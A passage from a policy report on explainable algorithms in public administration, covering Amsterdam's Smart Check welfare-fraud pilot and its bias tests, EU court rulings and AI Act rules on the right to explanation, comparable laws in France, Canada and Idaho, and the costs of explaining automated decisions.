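| Other twelve inputs together | | −0.25 |
| Total | | 0.40 |

A total of 0.40 becomes a score of 0.60, so the model flags him. But suppose the register lists one of his addresses twice. With the correct count of three addresses, that input would contribute 0.15, and his total would fall to 0.05 and his score to 0.51, below the threshold. The table shows an official which entry to check first, and Mr Visser could point out the duplicate if he saw the table.

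These contributions are the calculation itself, unlike the reasons that LIME produces. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) therefore calls such explanations exact. But Mr Visser still can't learn from them why four addresses should count against him.

### The claimants' council

In late 2021 the city presented the model to its Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives that advised on welfare. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, staff explained the data, the inputs and the tests for bias. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. The model then treated year of birth as a sign of fraud, which the council considered discriminatory. The council also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without democratic control. It thought that processing everyone's data in this way was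 disproportionate, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

The city removed age and some other inputs, then continued without the council's support. The presentation had been useful, because members could hardly have objected to year of birth without being told that the model used it. But a clearer explanation could not have answered their other two objections, which were about whether the city should use the model at all.

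Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed, because its members felt too strongly about the benefit system and feared another scandal. Surveys in Britain and America also found claimants somewhat less favourable towards AI than other people. Even so, a complaint that a measure is out of proportion to the problem deserves an answer, regardless of the feelings behind it.

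### The first bias and the attempt to remove it

Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
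| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants more harshly, while the last shows the opposite. When two groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, no adjustment can equalise all of these measures at once. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be victims of a mistake, and applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men also fared worse than women.

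None of the 15 inputs recorded nationality, so the difference must have come through inputs that correlate with it. Nobody could have seen this in a table like Mr Visser's, even though every contribution in it would have been accurate. The city found the bias by counting mistakes in each group. As Krishnan's argument implies, it could have done the same with an opaque model.

The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found the opposite pattern. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

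To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the past cases in its training data. Among applicants whose cases had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. Among applicants whose cases had not merited investigation, they did the reverse. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

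Full-time parents with nothing to investigate were already more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting widened the gap. The city did not notice this because it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Reweighting also made the explanations less complete. If it had lowered the contribution of Mr Visser's addresses from 0.50 to 0.35, his table would have shown the new number but not the policy decision behind it. To judge that decision, he would have needed a justification of the system as well as an explanation of his score.

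### The pilot

The register lists the pilot as running from April to July 2023, though Lighthouse Reports says the model was used on incoming applications between June and August. Almost 1,600 applications went through the model.

The journalists found that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited one. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. These biases had reversed since the first test and now ran in the same direction as the caseworkers'.

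The city's platform gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, partly because it is unclear what the city compared the model with. The Pulitzer Center article describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse's technical account states that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers, which ruled out a direct comparison on bias. Lighthouse also relied on totals that the city calculated for it, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results. The city lacked good evidence that Smart Check was better than caseworkers, though this doesn't establish that it was worse.

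The trial was small enough that "inconclusive" is a reasonable description of its bias result. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22 percent higher rate for women would mean that 98 of them were wrongly flagged. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 160 men instead, a gap of at least 22 percent would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time.

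The excess of investigations is easier to explain. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations, and more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. If exactly half of the training cases and 7 percent of real applicants merited investigation, and nothing else differed, Mr Visser's score of 0.60 would mean only about a 10 percent chance that he merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The table showing how much each factor contributed to his score would still have been exact, but it would not have shown that the threshold was wrong.

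### The decision to stop

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the project, recommended ending it. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. If the projected savings had been realistic, the model would have saved that much in under three months, so the cost alone was a poor reason to stop.

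De Koning wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser, concluded that it might be too early to use AI for this purpose and that the city had perhaps started with one of the most complicated systems. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, was uneasy about stopping because it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than officials, much as Zerilli and colleagues had.

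De Zwart thought the project was a bad idea from the start. He had warned that correcting the results for migrants as a whole might leave migrant women worse off, and that nobody can check every combination of groups. He would rather the city built an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that councillors heard about the project only in the month set for the pilot's launch, after officials had worked on it for years. Bagchi (2025) recounts in *AVG Onderzoek*, a report for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, that the city's audit office had also treated the choice to use such algorithms as a political one.

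Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* leaves open whether better methods could fix such systems or whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. The trial can't settle that question, but it is good evidence that a readable model can still be unfair and unwelcome. The city had recorded its choices, tested the results and given outsiders access, so it knew enough to stop after a few months, and others could check its reasons.

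Rotterdam's fraud model, by contrast, used 500 decision trees to score people on 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance. The city's own evaluation found it only 50 percent more accurate than random selection. The code included a test for bias that the city never used, and journalists needed nearly two years to obtain the model and its files, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*.

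### What the pilot left untested

Amsterdam did not run an opaque model on the same applications, so the pilot can't show whether explainability reduced accuracy. The old labels, which the city admitted were open to interpretation, would have caused errors in a complex model too. The pilot lasted only a few months, which was also too short to find out whether applicants would learn to manipulate the inputs.

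The city promised that the model would make clear which data had led to a flag, but the published results don't cover what an applicant could have done with that explanation. The city measured investigations and bias, not how many people found errors in their data. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the audit office written while the model's future was undecided, the city's executive agreed to work on informing people personally when algorithms play a part in decisions about them. It warned that labour, money and technical limits might make this difficult for existing algorithms.

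The executive also wrote that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. In 2024 a draft letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, proposed looking for it by having investigators check some people at random as well as those who had aroused suspicion. Random checks burden people whom nobody suspects, but they would show how often officials miss errors among people they trust. They would also give any future model a set of cases that earlier suspicions had not selected, which Smart Check never had.

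## Explanation laws in operation and what they cost

Amsterdam's executive expected it would be hard to tell people personally about the algorithms that affect them. Some governments have had laws requiring this for years, so their experience should show whether agencies can do it and what it costs.

The effects of these laws are hard to measure because a law usually applies to everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. It is also hard to find out whether agencies comply, since people rarely complain that an agency failed to explain an algorithm they have never heard of. Much of the evidence comes from campaigners and watchdogs who went looking for failures.

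### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed how companies and most public bodies handle personal data. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them, whether a computer or an official makes the decisions. Ms Vega could use it to find the wrong date in her record even if a clerk had added up her points by hand.

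Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires them, the person consents, or a law authorises them and protects the person's interests. Benefit offices would normally need such a law. When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

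None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 does, but it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation and isn't binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that people had a right only to a general description of the system, in effect a rule-level explanation. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

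### When a score counts as a decision

The right would be easy to avoid if it applied only when no human was involved. A German bank refused a woman a loan after getting her score from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for more information, but SCHUFA said it only supplied scores and the banks decided.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected this argument in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on the score, as banks did when they refused almost everyone whose score was too low. Otherwise the agency could say it had decided nothing, the bank could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score, and the applicant would get no explanation from either.

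The ruling could also cover public-sector scores that are officially only advice. A court might well treat the score as the decision if officials stop the benefits of 95 out of every 100 people a model flags, but probably not if they stop only 20. The court did not set a threshold, and a claimant can't easily find out how often officials follow the score. A person whose score led only to an investigation would also have to show that being investigated is serious enough for the ruling to apply.

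### What the explanation must contain

A dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month led the court to say what people are entitled to know. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score indicating very good credit, which evidently contradicted the assessment that had led to the refusal.

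An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that a woman scored by a company needed her data, the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

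In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. This largely settled the dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used. It can't avoid this duty by pointing to the system's complexity. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. But the court thought a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough.

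The words "actually applied" in effect require explanations to be faithful. The court added that if the company had used one calculation for the operator and another for the customer, it had to explain how it reached the result it gave the operator. An authority that relied on LIME might fail this standard, because LIME's reasons come from a second model. However, an accurate and concise explanation can still be too vague to expose an error like the swapped formula in OxRec.

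In *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the bioethicist Peter Douglas takes a stricter view, arguing that the right is workable only with interpretable models because post hoc methods merely approximate what a complex model did. This is a good objection to LIME, but not to counterfactuals from the original model. Douglas also assumes that complex models tend to be more accurate, but that advantage was small or absent in most of the comparisons on reoffending.

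The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must now show the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Eric Loomis had no such protection, though it depends on regulators and judges being able to assess a model. Governments may also pass laws restricting access where necessary and proportionate for purposes that include taxation and social security. An authority worried about people gaming its system would probably rely on that power.

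Enforcement was slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer enough information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing that decision, refused to act, although the company had told the customer nothing more. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after the Austrian decision.

### Police, courts and probation

The GDPR does not apply to police, prosecutors, criminal courts, prisons or probation services when they process data to deal with crime. That processing falls under a separate 2016 EU directive, which each country has put into its own law. Like the GDPR, the directive restricts fully automated decisions and gives people access to their data, but its access rules leave out the GDPR's reference to the logic involved in those decisions. Governments can limit access to protect an investigation or public security,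 and they can leave data in court files to the ordinary rules of criminal procedure.

Those rules may entitle a defendant to see the evidence against him. But data-protection law gives a customer refused a €10 phone contract a clearer right to an explanation than it gives a prisoner refused parole.

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to its risks, could partly fill this gap. Article 86 entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of a decision. It covers decisions based on the output of high-risk systems, even if an official makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits and assessing the risk of reoffending.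 The right does not apply to systems that run critical infrastructure or where other EU or national law restricts it.

Article 86 also applies only to AI, which probably excludes programs that carry out rules written entirely by people. And it covers only decisions "taken by the deployer", the organisation that uses the system. If a probation service calculates a score and a judge passes sentence, the service can say it made no decision and the judge can say he did not use the system. People scored by SCHUFA faced the same gap until the court closed it, and judges might interpret Article 86 in the same way.

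This is how the EU rules would probably apply to some of the people in earlier sections, if each decision were made once all the rules were in force:

| Person | Own data | Explanation under the GDPR | Explanation under the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ms Vega, suspended automatically by a points score | Yes | Yes | Probably not, if people chose the points |
| The Spanish widow whom BOSCO refused a discount | Yes | Yes | Probably not, because the rules were fixed |
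| A Rotterdam claimant flagged by 500 decision trees | Yes, unless a law restricts access | Only if officials relied heavily on the flag and its effects were serious enough | Perhaps, if choosing whom to investigate counts as a decision about benefits |
| A Dutch defendant scored by OxRec | Yes, with wider exceptions | No | Doubtful, since OxRec may not be AI and a judge decides |

### Has the 2026 amendment delayed the right?

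Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amendment to the AI Act took effect that postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists law enforcement, access to essential services and the administration of justice among the areas affected. The postponed rules are in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not mention it, so on paper the right already exists.

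Most people will probably have to wait to use the right, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An authority could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. A claimant could reply that the Act already lists the high-risk systems, and that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to postpone Article 86.

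The authority has a stronger argument for not explaining decisions made with systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111, published on EUR-Lex, the EU AI Act generally won't apply to high-risk systems introduced before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. But public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. A benefit office that introduced a system in 2026 could therefore argue that the Act doesn't require it to explain its decisions until then.

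The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in a decision about them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026). So even if the claimant's reading is right, she could demand an explanation before the Act required anyone to tell her that such a system was involved.

The legislators blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national regulators, and said that keeping the original date could significantly increase costs. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. But an office can tell Ms Vega which late reports it counted without a technical standard.

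### France's duty and the family-benefits score

French law covers more decisions than the GDPR does. Under the Digital Republic Act of 2016, a public body that bases a decision about someone on an algorithm must say so, even if an official makes the decision and the algorithm is a simple formula. If the person asks, the body must explain how much the algorithm contributed to the decision, what data it used and where they came from, how it weighted them in that person's case, and what operations it carried out. Larger bodies must also publish the rules of their main algorithms. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision without the required notice has been void.

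In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council approved fully automated administrative decisions, provided that the authority can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system dealt with their case. An authority may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. It can still use machine learning by training a model, checking it and then stopping it from changing. The Council also held that if an authority must keep an algorithm's workings secret, for example to protect criminal investigations, it can't let the algorithm decide alone.

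Compliance appears patchy. A few public bodies, including the cities of Antibes and Nantes, published lists of their algorithms. In November 2024 the Defender of Rights, France's official rights watchdog, reported that authorities were applying the transparency rules poorly. Researchers set up an independent inventory of public algorithms that month because official information was scarce.

Even a broad law can miss an important system. The family-benefits agency, CNAF, scores millions of households on the risk that their payments contain errors, and inspectors check those with high scores. In 2023 the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net published the code of versions that CNAF used between 2010 and 2018. In those versions, having a low income, being unemployed and receiving the minimum-income benefit each raised a household's score. CNAF withheld the current version, arguing that releasing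 it would help people cheat.

The law requires authorities to explain individual decisions, but an authority can argue that choosing whom to inspect is only a preparatory step. It can also rely on an exception that protects the detection of offences. A household might therefore learn why its benefit was reduced but not why inspectors came. In October 2024 La Quadrature and 14 other organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court. As in Spain, outsiders learned how the system worked through document requests and litigation, not from letters to the people it affected.

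### Canada's levels and Idaho's open files

Canada adjusts the duty to what is at stake. Under a federal directive that took effect in 2019, a department answers a questionnaire about each system that makes or assists decisions, and the answers place it at one of four levels. At Level I the effects are minor and brief, while at Level IV they are severe and permanent. As first issued, the directive required these explanations:

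| Level | What the department must provide |
| --- | --- |
| I | A general explanation of common results, for example on a website |
| II | An explanation of a refusal if the person asks |
| III and IV | An explanation with every refusal |

At Levels III and IV, a human must also make the final decision. A 2023 revision gave more detail on what an explanation should contain, including the main factors behind the decision.

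The approach in Canada's directive is close to the balancing test in *Mathews*, except that departments apply it before they start using a system. It saves money on trivial decisions, but it lets the department that wants the system assess its own risks. At Level II, people also have to ask for an explanation, and many won't. The directive is internal government policy, so a person can't easily sue over a breach. It covers federal immigration and prisons but not the provinces, which run most social assistance and administer most criminal courts.

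Departments have published few of the required assessments. In April 2024, researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tested, while the government's site listed only about 20 assessments. Many of the 303 tools did not need one, because they predated the directive or did not help make decisions about people. The gap is a reason to audit departments, but it does not prove that they broke the rules hundreds of times.

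Idaho, which once called its care-budget formula a trade secret, passed the most direct law on criminal risk scores in 2019. It applies to tools that courts use before trial to estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. The public must be able to inspect and test the builder's data and records, and defendants may see every calculation behind their own scores. Nobody can withhold this material in a lawsuit as a trade secret. Legislators dropped an early draft's requirement that tools be proven free of bias.

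A defendant in Idaho could therefore ask to see how their score was calculated, which Glenn Rodríguez had to work out by comparing score sheets. The law would not have helped Rodríguez or Loomis, because it does not cover parole or sentencing. It also doesn't require courts to count how many defendants ask to see their calculations or find mistakes in them, so its effect is hard to judge. It probably imposes little burden, since the weights of the Public Safety Assessment, one of the most widely used pretrial tools, are public anyway. A law that required COMPAS's calculations to be disclosed would be a stronger test of whether vendors would stop selling their tools.

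### What explanations cost

Two published figures give a rough idea of the cost, though both cover more than explanations. The European Commission puts the extra cost of complying with the AI Act at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). For a system that scores 30,000 people, as Rotterdam's did, the higher figure is about €1.35 a person. The consultancy Gartner estimated in 2020 that companies spent an average of about $1,400 to answer one request about personal data by hand. Such requests can require searching emails and many databases, whereas a benefit office should have the entries behind a score in one place.

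The gap between these figures suggests that the cost depends mainly on whether staff have to reconstruct each decision afterwards. Suppose an official who costs $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of the 10,000 letters that Ms Vega's city sends in a year. The letters cost $150,000, or $15 each, and take 2,500 hours. If the city hires no extra staff and a new claim takes two hours to process, 1,250 other claims will wait. The people waiting may have no income at all, so the delay is a more serious objection than the money.

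The city could avoid most of the delay by having the scoring program fill in the letter when it calculates the score. Officials would then spend time only on people who dispute an entry. Automating the letter is easy with a points formula but harder with a large model, because someone has to choose the counterfactuals and check that they make sense. An old system that doesn't record its inputs would need rebuilding first. Amsterdam spent about €535,000 on its explainable fraud model, but an opaque model would also have needed much of that work, such as testing for bias.

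Litigation is partly a cost of not explaining decisions. Idaho fought in court for about five years over care budgets that it had not properly explained. A duty to explain can also lead to lawsuits, since people who learn how a system works may find reasons to sue. But if a state loses such a case because its formula was unlawful, the cost comes from the formula, and the explanation only made the state bear it sooner.

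### What undetected mistakes cost

Mass errors can cost far more than letters explaining decisions. In the Dutch childcare affair, more than 40,000 parents have qualified as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. That is at least €1.2 billion, before the cost of handling their claims. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to people it had falsely accused of unemployment fraud, and Robodebt's settlements added A$587 million to the refunds.

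Explanations might not have saved all this money, because officials in Australia and the Netherlands continued even after others had exposed the problems. But explanations need not be very effective to be worth their cost. If the Dutch tax authority had sent detailed explanations to half a million families a year at €10 each, it would have spent €35 million over seven years. If €1.2 billion is a fair measure of the harm, a 3 percent chance of preventing the affair would have justified that expense.

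Correcting ordinary mistakes can also justify the cost of sending explanations. If an error costs a claimant $2,000, a $15 letter is worth sending when at least one in 133 leads to a correction. In the American study of credit reports, the rate of important corrections was about one in twenty, though trained helpers assisted.

In the authority's own accounts, the letter is an expense, and so is the extra money it must pay when the letter reveals an underpayment. An underpayment that nobody notices looks like a saving unless a court eventually orders compensation. An authority that complains that explanations are too expensive may therefore be right about its own budget, but the complaint may still be a poor guide to what the public gains or loses. A legislature that wants letters sent should probably fund them separately, so that they don't compete for money with the staff who process new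 claims.

### Checking letters against the law

Software might make good explanations cheaper by checking them before they are sent. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) describes a program that tests whether the reasons in a decision letter could justify the decision under the rules of CalFresh, California's food-benefit scheme. The method would work whether an official, a formula or a machine-learning model made the decision.

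Researchers used OpenAI's o1, a language model, to translate the regulations into logical rules, each linked to its source. One rule, for example, is that a household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model also translated the reasons in the letter. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, then checked whether the rules, reasons, facts and decision could all be true together.

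In one case, San Diego County had stopped a person's benefit because their income was too high. They had earned $728.11 and received $1,950.30 in unemployment insurance, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed the decision to an approval but kept the same reason, it found a contradiction and identified the income rule.

They did the same with 50 cases from public records of appeal hearings, testing each with its real outcome and with the opposite one. The program was right 97.7 percent of the time. It consistently listed the rule that a faulty explanation had broken, but the scores for income cases suggest that it also listed about two other rules for each correct one. A claimant's lawyer could tolerate these false alarms, but an official checking hundreds of letters might soon start to ignore the warnings. Newer language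 models would probably translate the rules better than o1, which dates from 2024.

The test shows that the program can catch a letter whose reason supports the opposite decision. That mistake is so blatant that the researchers had to create it themselves, and the test therefore gives no error rate for real letters. The program might catch more realistic legal mistakes, such as citing a rule the claimant has not broken. It might also have flagged a Robodebt letter that treated an annual average as proof of fortnightly income, if whoever encoded the law had not copied the department's misreading of it.

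Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's program would not catch a false fact that appears in both the letter and the file. If San Diego had counted the same unemployment payment twice, the total would still have exceeded the limit and the reason would still have supported the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that a coherent explanation does not prove the decision was correct. An agency could use their program to stop letters that make no legal sense, but it would still have to list the payments it counted so that the claimant could spot a duplicate.
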